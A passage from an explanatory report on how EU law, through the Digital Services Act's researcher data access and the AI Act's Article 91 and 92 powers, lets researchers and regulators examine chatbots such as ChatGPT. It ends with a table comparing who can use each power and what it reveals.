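The rejection of one early application doesn't show that the system is closed. But the conditions on security, necessity and publication would be harder to meet for medical chats than for TikTok posts, many of which were public. They are also easier for large universities to meet, though small nonprofits have done some of the most persistent platform audits.

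The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026. Most concerned social media, and some concerned AI features. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that a Commission official said on 20 May that no researcher had yet obtained access. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's note written after the Irish regulator published its guidance in February, states that the regulator had not yet ordered any company to provide data. The delay in Ireland affects nearly all applicants because most of the largest services have their EU base there.

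There may have been progress since May. In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites. If AlgorithmWatch had received data by then, it was among the first to do so, but it may only have applied, which would mean nothing had changed since May. The investigation is the closest precedent for studying ChatGPT, because it also concerns the effects of a model writing answers from other people's pages.

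The companies' own reports are easier to obtain. On 1 December, Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, introduced a public library of risk assessments and audits that an AI assistant can search and cite by page. OpenAI's first risk assessment for ChatGPT may not be public until early 2028, because a company has three months after receiving the year's audit report to publish that year's assessment. The audit will test whether ChatGPT follows the Model Spec only if OpenAI relies on the Spec as a measure against a systemic risk.

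### The AI Act's powers over models

The AI Act gives researchers no right to data, but it gives regulators more direct access to the model. Article 91 lets the Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The EU's code of practice gives regulators part of what they need to audit a model's conduct, because companies that sign it agree to tell the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, how they intend their most advanced models to behave, including the principles a model should follow, the subjects it should refuse and its system prompt.

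Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can test a model itself when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

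The Commission would usually learn more about how a model behaves from the API than from the source code. The code shows how the software runs the model, but the model's behavior depends on its weights, which Article 92 doesn't mention. The article's phrase "technical means" may be broad enough to include tests on the weights and activations, though a company could dispute that. The Commission could also use an API without the limits ordinary customers face and insist on a fixed snapshot of the model.

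These powers apply from 2 August 2026 under the text the EU adopted in 2024. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, chiefly to delay the act's separate rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software.

| Power | Who can use it | What it can reveal about a chatbot's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40(12) | Independent researchers, including at nonprofits | Custom GPTs and possibly answers to test prompts |
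| DSA, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers, through a regulator | How often a behavior occurs in real use |
| DSA, Article 37 | An auditor the company hires | Whether the company manages risks as the DSA requires |
| DSA, regulators' own powers | The Commission and the Irish regulator | Logs, internal tests and explanations of algorithms |
| AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission | Intended behavior and the developer's test results |
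| AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office and experts the Commission appoints | How a model answers chosen prompts |

Since the Commission enforces both laws against OpenAI, it could in principle use ChatGPT's logs to learn what people ask, then put the same questions to a fixed copy of the model. It would first have to settle whether it may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other. Outside researchers can't start an evaluation under Article 92. The article also doesn't require the Commission to publish its findings, whereas vetted researchers must publish theirs.
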